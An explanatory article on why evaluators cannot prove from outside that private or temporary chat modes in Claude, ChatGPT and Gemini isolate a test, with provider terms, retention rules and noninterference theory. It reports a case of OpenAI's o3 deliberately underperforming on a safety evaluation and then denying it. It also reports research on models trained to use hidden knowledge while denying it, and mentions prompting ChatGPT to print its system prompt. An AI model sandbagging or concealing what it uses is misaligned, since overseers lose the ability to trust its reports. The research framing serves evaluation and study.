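# Isolation claims in AI evaluations run in private or incognito chat modes: why they cannot be proven from outside and how to support them

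## How private modes work and what providers promise

An isolation claim is a tester's statement that nothing about them or their earlier chats reached the AI model during a test, and that nothing from the test was kept or sent elsewhere. These claims often accompany AI evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. Usually, the only support for the claim is that the evaluator ran the prompts in the chatbot's private mode.

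"Private mode" is a loose name for any setting that a provider labels incognito, temporary or private chat. Anthropic offers incognito chats in Claude, OpenAI and Google offer temporary chats in ChatGPT and Gemini, and Meta has an Incognito Chat. Despite the similar names, each provider decides what its setting switches off and can change this later. These changes take effect on the provider's computers, where the evaluator can't see them. Before testing, an evaluator therefore has to find out what happens to a message on those computers and exactly what the provider has promised about it.

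### From the app to the model and the logs

Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini all run as hosted sessions, meaning that the model runs on the provider's servers and users reach it through an app or through an API (application programming interface), which software developers use. When a tester sends a message in the app, the app also sends the provider proof of which account is signed in and some technical details about the device. Software on the server then builds a longer text around the message, beginning with the system prompt, which contains the provider's standing instructions. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps use one at the start of every conversation to supply current information and encourage certain behaviour, such as objectivity about facts.

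After the system prompt, the server may add account context, which is information tied to the account, such as a name, stated preferences or custom instructions (directions that a user writes once and the app applies to every chat). It may also add memory, which is notes or summaries from earlier chats. The request for dinner ideas follows. The model processes the whole text and produces a reply, which the server sends to the app. The provider stores a copy of the exchange. Automated systems can scan that copy for rule violations, and staff can sometimes read it.

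A model's context window is the text it can take into account at one time. The window contains everything the server has assembled, and all of it can shape the answer. If a memory note records that the tester is vegetarian, the dinner ideas will probably contain no meat, even though the tester never mentioned being vegetarian in the current chat.

Context is separate from the model's weights, the billions of numbers that are set in training and stay fixed while people use the model. A memory feature doesn't change the weights, because the server only adds text to the context window. Training on users' chats does change the weights of later models, and no setting can take a chat back out of them. Under the consumer rules in Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, a user who turns off model training keeps old and new chats out of future training, but the data remain in training runs already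 under way and in finished models. An evaluator therefore can't use a private mode to rule out that the model was trained on a test question. If someone pasted the question into an ordinary chat last year with training allowed, it may have affected the weights that an incognito chat now uses.

Account context can include a lot of information. Embrace The Red's *How ChatGPT Remembers You* (2025) describes a security researcher's attempt to find out what ChatGPT placed before the model. The researcher asked the model, then OpenAI's o3, to print the headings and contents of its system prompt, and repeated this on a second account. The printout from the main account contained saved memories with their dates, 15 notes on how the user liked answers, 8 notes on past topics, about a dozen facts about the user, and some 40 recent chats, which included everything the user had typed but none of ChatGPT's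 replies. It also listed the name on the account, the account's age and subscription plan, and the user's country, local hour, browser, screen size and dark mode setting. Models sometimes invent text when users ask them to recite such material, and the researcher caught ChatGPT inventing memories, so the details are uncertain. The general findings were the same on both accounts, but they describe ChatGPT as it was in the spring of 2025.

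The profile recorded that the user had expertise in adversarial testing of AI systems and had repeatedly asked ChatGPT to remember invented keywords to test its recall. Such notes in a model's context window are good evidence that the user is a tester, and the model may answer differently as a result. Embrace The Red also concluded that one user may fail to reproduce another's result because their accounts have different histories.

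OpenAI has since rebuilt ChatGPT's memory feature. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, as it stood in October 2026, says that ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, stored files and content from connected apps such as Gmail, and may also use the account name. A "Sources" panel may appear under a reply to show what contributed to it, but OpenAI warns that the panel may not show every factor. Even in an ordinary chat, therefore, the user cannot rely on the panel for a complete list of what was in the context window.

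When a request goes through the API instead of the app, the developer writes the system prompt and normally supplies any earlier conversation. Anthropic's updates to its app's system prompt do not apply to the API, and OpenAI offers custom instructions only in the ChatGPT app. The legal terms also differ. OpenAI's consumer *Privacy Policy* excludes API content, which customer agreements govern. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, the company deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days unless the customer uses a service with longer storage, the two have agreed otherwise (for example, on zero data retention), or Anthropic needs the data to enforce its usage policy or obey the law. These terms can also change. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that Anthropic has decided to require 30-day retention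 for its most capable models.

Results from the app and the API come from different setups, even when the model has the same name in both. A tester cannot easily recreate the app's setup through the API. For its current models, Anthropic publishes one version of the core system prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off, so someone testing with search on cannot look up the exact text.

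### Private windows and private modes

The term "incognito" is misleading because it comes from web browsers, where private mode works on the user's own device. When a private window closes, the browser deletes that session's history and cookies so that the next person at the computer will not find them. Websites still receive everything the visitor sends. If a tester opens a private window and signs in to ChatGPT, the account is unchanged, and the server can still attach the same memory and instructions as in a normal window.

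A chatbot's private mode depends on the provider's server. The app marks the chat as temporary, and the server is then supposed to leave certain material out of the context window and store the exchange under different rules. Claude's interface shows a black border and a label while the mode is on. The border confirms that the user pressed the button, but it is not evidence of what the server did next.

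Signing out does more than a private window to separate chats from an account. Google states in its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) that it does not associate signed-out chats with a Google account, but that it still processes data such as the IP address and browser type, under its general privacy policy instead of the Gemini notice.

Several other settings sound private but isolate a chat much less than private modes do. Locked chats, listed in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) under 20 October, hide a conversation behind a PIN. They can still draw on regular memory, and the account's retention and training settings still apply. Claude lets a user turn memory off for one chat. According to Anthropic's *Use incognito chats*, Claude then neither uses memory nor adds to it, but the chat stays in the history, where Claude can find it when searching past chats from another conversation.

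### Isolation in two directions

That last case shows why "isolation" needs to be split into two terms. Inward isolation means that nothing about the tester, the account or other sessions influences the model's answers in this session. Outward isolation means that the provider does not keep, review, share or train on anything from this session, or use it in other sessions. Claude with memory off for one chat comes closer to inward isolation than to outward isolation.

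Any measurement of a model's ordinary behaviour needs inward isolation. Someone who counts how often a chatbot refuses dangerous requests, or looks for political slant in its answers, usually wants to know how it treats a user it has no information about. A forgotten custom instruction to be blunt and skip the warnings would distort the count. The style of the prompts might also distort it by revealing who wrote them, and no setting can prevent that. Retention hardly matters here, because storing the transcripts doesn't change the answers already given.

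Outward isolation matters when prompts must stay secret. An unpublished benchmark loses its value once its questions enter a training set, because a later model can then score well by recall. A security researcher who describes an unpatched flaw to a chatbot also needs the prompts to stay secret, as does a hospital that tests a chatbot on patient records. These testers may care little whether their own preferences influenced the replies.

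Repeated trials need isolation in both directions, so that each chat neither receives information from the others nor passes information to them. If an evaluator asks the same question in 100 new chats and treats the answers as independent, anything carried from the first chat into the second breaks that assumption. Isolation would be a mistake in some other studies. An evaluator studying how personalization changes a chatbot's medical advice wants the account context present and needs to record it.

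### Reading the terms

The evaluator's first task, which requires no prompts, is to find the provider's current terms for the exact mode, plan and app and note what they cover in each direction. The main documents for ChatGPT and Gemini are OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* and the Google notice. Google's *Use Gemini Apps* adds a list of what temporary chats cannot do. The table shows the terms as of the start of December 2026.

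| | Claude, incognito chat | ChatGPT, temporary chat | Gemini, temporary chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory read | No | Unpersonalized: no. Personalized: yes | No; Google rules out personalized responses |
| Memory written | No | No, unless the user saves the chat | No |
| Preferences read | Yes: personal preferences and styles | Unpersonalized: no. Personalized: custom instructions and plugins | Not stated for saved instructions; general location still in use |
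| Training | No | No, unless the user saves the chat and the account allows training | No |
| Retention | 30 days by default; longer if an Enterprise customer sets it so | Up to 30 days | 72 hours, with the account |
| Exceptions | Flagged chats up to 2 years, their safety scores up to 7; data with feedback 5 years | Safety context from earlier chats stays on; third parties keep what a custom GPT's actions send them | Human review for safety; up to 3 years for reviewed chats |
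| Provider and date | Anthropic, December 2026 | OpenAI, rules of 27 August 2026 | Google, version of 10 August 2026 |

Claude's incognito mode is the clearest example of a private chat that still receives information from the user's account. Anthropic confirms that Claude can access the user's personal preferences and custom styles there. A tester who once set a preference for short answers without caveats will still get them in incognito mode, and may report terseness as a trait of the model.

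By OpenAI's description, ChatGPT's unpersonalized setting removes more, since it excludes memory, custom instructions and plugins. But OpenAI does not say whether account and device data of the kind Embrace The Red found, such as the country or the local hour, still reach the model. This omission matters in practice because OpenAI announced on 21 August 2026 that ChatGPT had become better at taking the user's local time into account, and it made no exception for temporary chats.

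Google's wording needs the closest reading of the three. Temporary chats give no personalized responses, which presumably means that Gemini ignores the user's saved instructions, though Google does not mention them by name. Google always collects location, by default from the IP address or from the home or work address in the account, so that it can usefully answer questions about things like the weather. Google also says that it uses the last 24 hours of "your chat" as context for its replies. The singular suggests that this means only the conversation in progress, but a tester who opens ten temporary chats in one afternoon would still want firmer wording, because the test depends on each chat being isolated from the other nine.

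All three providers promise not to train on private chats, but all three keep copies. Google keeps them for the shortest time, 72 hours, which it says it needs to respond, protect users and recover from a possible system failure. However, its human reviewers can read temporary chats for safety purposes, and Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, with no exemption for temporary ones. Anthropic keeps private chats for 30 days, but extends this to two years if its automated systems flag a chat as a breach of the usage policy. It can keep the scores those systems assign for seven years. In its terms for organisations, Anthropic promises to delete incognito chats within 30 days unless they are flagged.

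These exceptions affect safety testing most, because the classifiers are meant to catch prompts about weapons, abuse or self-harm. An evaluator who has spent a week on such prompts should not quote the 30-day figure alone. Clicking the thumbs-down button also extends storage, since Anthropic keeps data associated with feedback for five years. Legal duties can lengthen storage further. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* states that the company may keep deleted chats longer for security or legal obligations, and OpenAI has had to comply with a court order on retention in its dispute with *The New York Times*.

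Employers with certain business accounts can read their testers' private chats, even though the chats don't appear in the history list. Owners of Anthropic Team and Enterprise accounts can export incognito chats, and Enterprise customers can also retrieve them through the Compliance API, an interface for auditing what employees do. OpenAI gives eligible Enterprise customers the same kind of access to temporary chats for 30 days, even if the customer has chosen a different retention period.

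Private modes also remove features, which changes what is being tested. In the newer version of Claude's interface, Claude cannot create files or run code in incognito chats, which also do not work inside projects. Gemini's temporary chats do not support Gems (customised versions of the assistant) or many connected apps. If a model does badly on a data-analysis task in such a chat, the missing tools may be the cause.

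A provider's pages do not always agree, so they are worth comparing. Google's announcement of the feature, *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features*, gives processing feedback as one reason for the 72 hours, while the help page lists feedback among the things a temporary chat does not allow. This discrepancy matters little, but others bear directly on the isolation claim. An evaluator who saved the terms on the day of the test and recorded the plan, app and chosen setting is much better able to resolve them.

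### How ChatGPT's temporary chat changed

OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (13 February 2024) said that temporary chats would not appear in the user's history, use memory or be used to train models. Memory then consisted of saved details. On 10 April 2025, OpenAI began extending memory to include all of a user's past conversations, starting with paying users, so the promise not to use memory came to exclude those conversations too.

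In its FAQ of 10 February 2026, which survives in an archived copy, OpenAI offered users a "blank slate" but said two sentences later that ChatGPT would still follow their custom instructions. An evaluator who read only the first statement would have wrongly concluded that custom instructions did not apply.

The rule has since changed, though the date is hard to establish from OpenAI's own pages. OpenAI's *Temporary Chats on the ChatGPT macOS app* still gave the old rule after the change, even though the page was marked as recently updated. The surrounding text is plainly out of date, since it says the macOS app is open to a small portion of users and promises everyone else access later in the year. The release notes are better evidence. In the entry for 27 August 2026, OpenAI announced the choice between personalized and non-personalized temporary chats, made non-personalized the default,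 and stated that this default uses no memory, custom instructions or plugins. In Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT* (2026), dated 29 August, Steffen Zahn confirmed that the menu's default entry was "Non-personalized" and reported that the menu had also appeared on a free account in Germany.

In its main article on temporary chat, OpenAI now names no default and simply asks users to choose before the first message. But its release notes show no later revision of the August rule up to 30 October, and Releasebot's *ChatGPT Updates & Release Notes* (2026), an independent copy, shows none up to 2 December. The change therefore dates from 27 August 2026, and unpersonalized is very likely still the default. OpenAI called the change a rollout, so some accounts may have received it days later. Company workspace restrictions also override the individual user's choice.

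As a result, the meaning of "we used a temporary chat" depends on the date of the test and the setting the tester chose. In July 2026, a temporary chat followed any custom instructions on the account but could not use memory. In October, it used neither unless the tester picked the personalized setting, which applied the custom instructions and also let ChatGPT use memory. If a report gives neither the date nor the setting, readers can't tell which of these conditions applied.

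The August change also added an option to save temporary chats. A saved temporary chat becomes a regular one and follows the account's memory and training settings from that moment, even if it began unpersonalized. An evaluator who saves the chat as a record of the test gives up most of the test's outward isolation. Copying the text into a file on one's own computer avoids this problem.

### Safety summaries

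Whatever the user selects, safety summaries can still carry information between chats. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (14 May 2026) describes them as short, factual notes about earlier conversations that ChatGPT can use when a later one raises a serious safety concern. Such notes help because a question about someone's daily routine looks harmless on its own, but much less so if the same user spoke last week of wanting to hurt that person.

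A model that OpenAI trained for safety reasoning writes the notes. Mental health professionals, including psychiatrists and psychologists with forensic experience, advised on when the model should write a note, how much earlier conversation is relevant and how long ChatGPT should take it into account. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited, unspecified time and says they are distinct from personalization and long-term memory. They cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI has said it might use similar methods for biology and cybersecurity. ChatGPT may calm the conversation down, withhold details or steer the user towards something safer when a relevant note is in its context.

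OpenAI measured the effect with internal tests on difficult cases, in which the risk became clear only over several conversations. On GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, safe responses improved by 52% in cases of harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. Within a single long conversation, where no note from another chat is needed, the gains from the same round of updates were 16% and 50%, respectively. OpenAI gives no starting values and does not specify whether these are relative gains or percentage points. In more than 4,000 evaluations of the notes, the average score was 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some notes presumably contain mistakes. There was no noticeable loss of quality in ordinary chats.

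Turning memory off does not turn off safety context from earlier conversations. OpenAI states this on its memory page and repeats it in its article on temporary chat, directly after describing the personalized and unpersonalized settings. This placement suggests that even an unpersonalized temporary chat can receive such context.

OpenAI has not said whether temporary chats also feed the safety summaries, and its May announcement does not mention temporary chats. OpenAI promises that these chats create no memories, but it treats safety summaries as separate from memory, so the promise does not settle the question. The company may also keep a copy of each temporary chat for up to 30 days for what it calls "safety purposes". An evaluator has to plan for both possibilities.

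If an evaluator wants to know how ChatGPT responds to veiled threats of violence, they might send 200 variants from one account over a week. After the first few dozen, a note may exist that this user keeps asking about hurting people, and ChatGPT would then answer the remaining prompts more cautiously. The share of safe answers would rise during the test, and the average would not describe a new user or any real returning one. The bias could be large. If a fresh account would get safe answers to 50% of the prompts, and if OpenAI's 52% is a relative gain that carries over to these prompts, the figure with summaries in place would be 76%. OpenAI chose its cases to be hard, so an ordinary set of prompts may show a much smaller shift, but even a fraction of that gap could exceed the difference between two models being compared. If the evaluator tested a newer model on the same account a few days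 later, the history from the first test would still be there, and that alone might make the newer model look safer.

A study of how ChatGPT treats a person in a lasting crisis should include the summaries in what it measures. But it is a mistake to report results from an account with a history of violent prompts as if they showed how ChatGPT treats a user with no history.

Self-harm prompts can also lead to someone outside the chat being contacted. ChatGPT users can name a Trusted Contact, whom OpenAI can notify when a serious concern about self-harm comes up. OpenAI gives the contact the general reason and encourages them to check in, but doesn't share the transcript. Anyone planning to send such prompts in bulk should use an account without a Trusted Contact, because the tests could trigger a false alarm.

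## Why tests from outside cannot prove isolation

The provider's terms describe what should happen on its servers. A tester who doesn't want to rely on them can test the private mode directly, for example by telling the chatbot an invented fact in one chat and asking about it in the next. This can expose a leak, but even many repetitions can't prove there is none, because some failures of isolation have no effect that the tester can see.

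### Providers that look the same from outside

Two hypothetical providers run the same model on the same software. The first deletes every private chat as soon as the tester closes it. The second, an archiving provider, also copies each private chat to a disk that no part of the chat service ever reads. The tester sends both providers the same first prompt.

The transcript is everything the tester sends and observes, including delays, error messages and bills. The archived copy does not affect the transcript, so both providers return the same first reply. (Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so strictly speaking both return the same possible replies with the same probabilities.) Even if the tester bases each prompt on earlier replies, the same replies lead to the same prompts, so the transcripts match to the end of the test. Any rule for judging a transcript therefore gives both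 providers the same verdict. If the deleting provider passes, the archiving provider passes too, although it has broken outward isolation in every chat.

Real services resemble the archiving provider more than the deleting one, and testers know about the stored copies only because the companies disclose them.

A conditional provider would delete most private chats but carry information from one to the next when some condition holds, such as the user mentioning a certain illness or the account being more than a year old. Until the tester happens to meet that condition, the transcript is the same as it would be with a provider that deletes every private chat. The tester can try many conditions, but has no list of them and can't try every combination.

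OpenAI's safety summaries are a documented case of conditional carry-over, because OpenAI reserves them for rare, high-risk situations. A tester who checked for carry-over with questions about recipes and holidays would probably find none, and could wrongly conclude that questions about violence produce none either.

A single clear leak refutes an isolation claim, but no number of clean runs can rule out either the archiving provider or the conditional one. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, describes the same asymmetry throughout computer security, where observation can show that a system is insecure but cannot show that an arbitrary system is secure.

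### What strict isolation means

Computer scientists have had an exact definition of strict isolation since Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, introduced noninterference. They model a computer system as a machine that changes state when users issue commands and shows each user some output in each state. Let w be any sequence of commands from all the users, and let G be a group of users. Removing every command that came from G leaves a shorter sequence, w′. The group G does not interfere with another user, u, if

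output to u after w = output to u after w′, for every possible w.

Suppose the members of G can create, change and delete a file that did not exist at the start. If G does not interfere with u, the system must always report to u that the file does not exist, whatever G has done with it.

In a private chat, u is the tester in the current session, and G is all other customers and the tester's own earlier sessions. Strict inward isolation then means that the chatbot would give the same replies if none of those other sessions had taken place. *Proof of Separability* (Rushby, 1982) expresses a similar idea in terms of hardware: each user of a shared system should see behaviour indistinguishable from that of a machine dedicated to that user. Someone testing a hosted chatbot has no such machine to compare against.

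The definition compares two histories, only one of which happens. A tester can imitate the other by sending the same prompts from an account full of memories and from an empty account. This varies the saved memories, custom instructions and past chats. It does not remove the other customers, any safety scores that the provider's classifiers have attached to the account, or the account's place in a staged rollout of a new feature. The tester also cannot hold everything else fixed, because the two accounts differ in age and their messages reach the servers at different times.

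### Why one run is not enough

An auditor cannot prove isolation by studying a single run more closely. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) call one complete execution of a system a trace. An auditor can check some rules on each trace separately, such as a rule that the system may not write to the network after reading from a file. The auditor cannot check noninterference this way, because whether one trace is acceptable depends on which other traces the system can produce. Clarkson and Schneider call requirements on the whole set of traces hyperproperties.

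Suppose a chatbot recommends a lentil curry in an incognito chat to a user who has a memory note about being vegetarian. Nothing in the reply is suspicious. It is a leak if the chatbot would have suggested roast chicken without the note, but the reply alone can't show whether it would have.

Clarkson and Schneider also describe a toy system that chooses, unpredictably, to output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Both outputs are possible whatever the secret is, so the list of possible outputs doesn't reveal it. But if the system makes each of its three choices equally often and the secret is 1, it will output 1 two-thirds of the time, and anyone who watches enough runs can work out the secret. A chatbot's answers also vary from run to run, so a tester checking whether hidden data affects them has to compare how often each answer occurs, not just which answers can occur.

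Two runs are enough to refute some versions of noninterference. One of these, observational determinism, requires that a system look deterministic to a user who can't see the secret data. If two runs look the same to that user at the start and visibly differ later, the system has failed. Clarkson and Schneider imagine an observer who sees only the system's outward behaviour but can reset it at any time. Someone testing a hosted chatbot has less power than this observer, because opening a new chat clears the conversation but doesn't reset the provider's databases.

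Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues (2019), in *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties*, studied what can be concluded from software that monitors runs as they occur. Their first example is a policy that requires a certain event to happen at the same time in every run. The monitor can detect a violation as soon as the timing differs between two runs, but it can never confirm that the system obeys the policy, because there may always be runs it hasn't observed. Another policy requires every run to have a matching partner. The monitor can't detect violations of that policy either, because the missing partner might always be the next run. They prove that this holds for a broad class of policies, and they address it by giving the monitor some information about how the program works inside.

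Proof is possible with a full description of the system. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) explains that an algorithm can decide whether a finite model of a system satisfies properties of this kind if they are stated in a suitable logic. An outside tester doesn't have that model, and an insider who does must still show that it matches the software in use. Goguen and Meseguer insisted in 1982 that a proof about a design has to extend to the code.

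### Hidden channels and deletion

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a problem that outward isolation raises. A customer gives data to a service and wants to stop it from passing the data to the service's owner. The service could leak the data through files or messages, but it could also use less obvious routes. It could encode a few bits of the data in the customer's bill, since the owner gets a copy. It could also vary how hard it works the machine, so that another program could read the data from the changes in speed. Lampson called routes that were never intended to carry information covert channels, and doubted that anyone could find a rigorous way to identify all of them in a system of even moderate complexity.

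Lampson required a confined service to keep nothing from one call to the next, and to call only programs that are also confined or that the customer trusts. Hosted chatbots do not meet these conditions, because the provider stores the conversations and runs other software on them, such as safety classifiers. The provider or its suppliers also control the operating system, which Lampson hoped the customer could trust to enforce the rules.

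Deletion is even harder to prove from outside. An inward leak affects a measurement only if it changes the model's replies, which the tester can read, but a stored copy may change nothing the tester sees. When a chat disappears from the history list, the tester learns only that the app no longer displays it. To prove deletion, the tester would have to rule out a copy in every database, backup and error log, including any contractor's.

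Under the 30-day limit on ChatGPT's temporary chats, OpenAI may still hold a copy of a chat on day 29 but, barring the exceptions, should not on day 31. The tester's screen looks the same on both days. If the provider failed to delete a copy, evidence might eventually appear, such as an invented phrase from the chat in a later model's answers. That would refute the promise of deletion, but years without such evidence would not confirm it.

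Noninterference between customers doesn't require deletion. The archiving provider satisfies it because no customer ever sees an effect of the stored copy. Outward isolation is stricter because it also protects the session from the provider's reviewers and training runs. To test that directly, the evaluator would have to see what the reviewers see.

### Results apply to one route and one date

A clean result also goes out of date. In *KeyPooling*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied whether one customer of a service that passes requests on to model providers could detect another customer's prompts. They treat isolation as a property of the exact route a request takes, including the credentials and any fallback server, and hold that an outside experiment supports a conclusion about one route during one period. Two requests for the same model can take different routes if one fails at first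 and the service retries it elsewhere. Sun and colleagues also point out that finding no sign of sharing may mean only that the lookup failed that time, which is a particular problem for tests for shared caches.

A correct finding can soon stop being true, as the August change to ChatGPT's temporary chats showed. OpenAI announced that change, but a provider can also alter its servers without telling anyone, so the tester has to repeat the check if the study runs for weeks.

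### What the model says about itself

Many testers ask the chatbot whether it knows anything about them. A "no" is useless as evidence of outward isolation, because the model has access only to its context window, which doesn't show what the provider will do with the transcript. A "no" doesn't prove inward isolation either, because a model can use account context or memory in that window and still deny having it.

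Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use information while denying that they had it. For one of them, they trained Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, on 500 examples of users' questions about topics such as health and lifestyle, with answers that always suited a user of one gender. They added examples in which the model refused to reveal this knowledge. When asked directly, the trained model replied that it had no information about the user's gender. Yet on questions with two possible answers, where the correct one depended on gender, it did about as well as the original model did when the prompt stated the user's gender. Measurements of its internal activity during a denial also showed strong signals of that gender.

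Another model in the same study is closer to the case of hidden account context. Cywiński and colleagues put an encoded instruction in the model's prompt, such as to reply in Polish or in three sentences, and trained the model to obey the instruction without ever disclosing it. The model, based on Llama 3.3 70B, learned to follow even encoded instructions that were not in its training data. If a user had asked about hidden instructions, the model would have denied having any, in a reply that followed the hidden instruction.

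The researchers created this behaviour on purpose, so their experiments don't show that ordinary chatbots conceal account data. They do show that a model can use information and still give a sincere-sounding denial. Other evidence comes from models that nobody trained to keep secrets. Cywiński and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 deliberately underperformed on a fictional safety evaluation and then denied it. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes tests in which researchers inserted false reasoning into models' private notes, such as a reason to leave Einstein out of an answer. It reports that the inserted reasoning affected the models' answers but the models wouldn't admit its influence.

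Indirect questions work better. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a test in which researchers add a hint that points to a wrong answer, in one version by referring to an answer the model supposedly gave earlier. They can then check whether the hint changes the model's choice and, separately, whether the model mentions it. An evaluator can borrow the first check by setting tasks on which the suspected account information would change the answer, and so rely on the model's behaviour instead of its own report of what it knows.

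A positive answer is stronger evidence than a denial if it contains a detail the model could hardly have guessed. If an incognito chat produces the name of the tester's dog, isolation has failed. The tester still has to check the detail, because Embrace The Red found that ChatGPT had invented memories.

### How other users can change an answer

Strict isolation can fail even when the provider keeps every promise and no personal information moves between sessions. Many evaluators set a model's temperature to zero to make its answers repeatable. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token (a word or part of a word), and at zero it always chooses the most probable one. The answers still vary, and Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) traces most of the variation to other people's use of the same servers.

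To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch is larger when the service is busy. The size of the batch can change the order in which the software adds up long lists of numbers. The order affects the result because computers round as they go. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, the result is 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it does the subtraction first, the result is 0.1. Differences like this slightly shift the model's probabilities. When two tokens are almost equally probable, that can change which one the model outputs, and the rest of the answer then builds on a different token.

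Thinking Machines, an AI company, measured the effect on Qwen3-235B, a large open model. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and let each answer run to 1,000 tokens. The model produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the company switched to software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

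The company ran this experiment on a server it controlled, so the numbers may not match those of any commercial chatbot. But it argues that nearly all hosted models vary for the same reason, since users can't control how busy the service is. It also states that requests in a batch affect each other only through the batch size, and that no information leaks between them.

Under Goguen and Meseguer's definition, this is still interference. If the other customers had sent no requests, the batch would have been smaller and the tester might have received a different answer. In principle, the tester could learn something about how busy the server was, much as programs in Lampson's example signal through the machine's speed. Making the answers consistent slows the service down. On a smaller model, Thinking Machines took 42 seconds to answer 1,000 requests with the consistent software, which it had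 done little to optimise, and 26 seconds with the standard software.

Because of this variation, a difference between two answers is very weak evidence of a leak. No single answer made up more than 7.8% of the Feynman set, so two answers picked at random would differ more than nine times out of ten. If one had come from an account with memories and the other from an empty account, a tester comparing them word for word could easily have attributed a difference caused by rounding to memory.

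### No material influence

Evaluators therefore need a weaker property than strict isolation, which is that nothing hidden has a material influence on the quantity they measure. Let M be that quantity, such as the share of dangerous requests that a chatbot refuses. Let h₀ be a reference condition, for example a new account with no history, and let h be any other hidden condition that the claim covers. The property holds if

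|average of M under h − average of M under h₀| < δ

for every such h. The threshold δ is the largest shift that would leave the study's conclusion unchanged. If two models refuse 60% and 70% of the requests, a shift of one percentage point in either figure would not affect which is more cautious, but a shift of twelve points could reverse the order. The evaluator should set δ before looking at the results.

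Whether an influence is material depends on the measurement. In the Feynman experiment, a grader checking whether the model knew the physicist's city of birth could accept both versions after the split at the 103rd token, because Queens is part of New York City. But a grader who scored the answers by exact match with a stored text would get different scores depending on server load.

The unchanged average also has to be the one the study reports. A forgotten custom instruction might make a chatbot refuse more medical questions and fewer legal ones without changing its overall refusal rate. If the study compares topics, the rate for each topic has to be unchanged.

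This weaker property is still a claim about every hidden condition in its scope, so outside tests can't prove it either. But the evaluator can narrow the scope to conditions that are plausible for the study and look for effects above a stated size. Safety summaries probably don't matter for a test of cooking advice, but they might matter more than anything else for a test of veiled threats. This approach doesn't help with outward isolation, where there is no measured quantity to protect.

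### Whether the point is trivial

A sceptic might reply that nobody can prove a negative by observation. Doctors cannot prove that a drug never causes a rare reaction, yet they prescribe it after a trial of reasonable size. On this view, an isolation check leaves some doubt, as any other experiment does.

Tests with planted markers work for leaks that occur at random. If each new chat has the same independent chance of picking up a planted fact, a long run of clean chats puts an upper limit on that chance. With a leak rate of 1%, for example, 300 clean chats in a row would occur only about 5% of the time.

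Repeated testing can miss a conditional leak entirely. Suppose information carries over only after a safety classifier has flagged the account, and the tester's account has no flags. The tester will never see a leak, and the next 10,000 chats will be as clean as the first 300, while a flagged user might see a leak every day. A drug trial that leaves out the patients who react badly has the same weakness, but doctors can deliberately recruit older people or people with kidney disease. The evaluator doesn't know which conditions to test. Silent copying is worse, because it can't be observed through the chat under any condition.

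Herley's argument does contain a useful warning for evaluators. If nobody can observe that a system is secure, then nobody can show that a precaution was unnecessary, and precautions pile up. Herley mentions using a six-character, lower-case password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident. That doesn't prove the password is safe, but no observation could refute someone who insisted that a longer one was necessary. An evaluator who adds a step for every imaginable leak will never finish. It makes more sense to address the leaks that could shift the measured quantity by more than δ or expose material that must stay secret, and to name the rest in the report.

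### How far to trust a provider's promise

A more practical objection is that large companies have strong reasons to keep their word. A provider that secretly trained on incognito chats would risk lawsuits, regulators' penalties and the loss of business customers. Several employees would have to know about it, and any of them could speak out. On this argument, testers can rely on the published terms for the archived copies and rare conditions that their tests can't reach.

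This is a good reason to consider deliberate, large-scale deception unlikely. But liability deters a company only to the extent that someone might discover the breach. Lampson noticed that a customer who gets wrong results from a service has evidence to support a claim, whereas a leak of confidential data generally leaves no sign that anything has happened.

Most of the ways a promise could mislead an evaluator don't involve dishonesty. An engineer can introduce a bug that attaches memory to the wrong chats, and the company may not notice for weeks. A help page can go on describing an old rule, as one of OpenAI's did after the August change. A court can order a company to keep data it meant to delete. And a company is bound only by what it has written, so if a safety summary shifts an evaluator's results, for example, the company hasn't broken a promise.

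How far to rely on the provider's promise depends on how much harm a failure would do. For a study of refusal rates, a specific, current statement from the provider and some clean tests are a reasonable basis for treating hidden influence as small. A hospital that enters patient records, or a team whose benchmark took a year to build, could suffer lasting harm from a single undetected copy. They need evidence from inside the system, such as an independent audit or a signed hardware report of the software a server is running, or they need to run the model on their own machines.

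## Preparing a clean session and repeating the test by other routes

A tester can't inspect the provider's server, but can remove most of the personal material that the server might give the model. The tester can first change settings, which takes minutes, and then repeat the test through a different route to the model, which takes more work and may test a different product. These steps concern only inward isolation, which means keeping personal material out of the test chat, and don't stop the provider from storing that chat.

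### Clearing the account

The tester should first delete stored preferences and custom instructions, because Claude reads preferences even in incognito mode. This takes a few minutes and leaves the account's name, memory and past chats in place. Copying the settings into a file before deleting them preserves them and lets readers see which settings the account had before the test. In ChatGPT, the unpersonalized setting should have the same effect, but deleting the instructions as well protects against picking the wrong menu entry.

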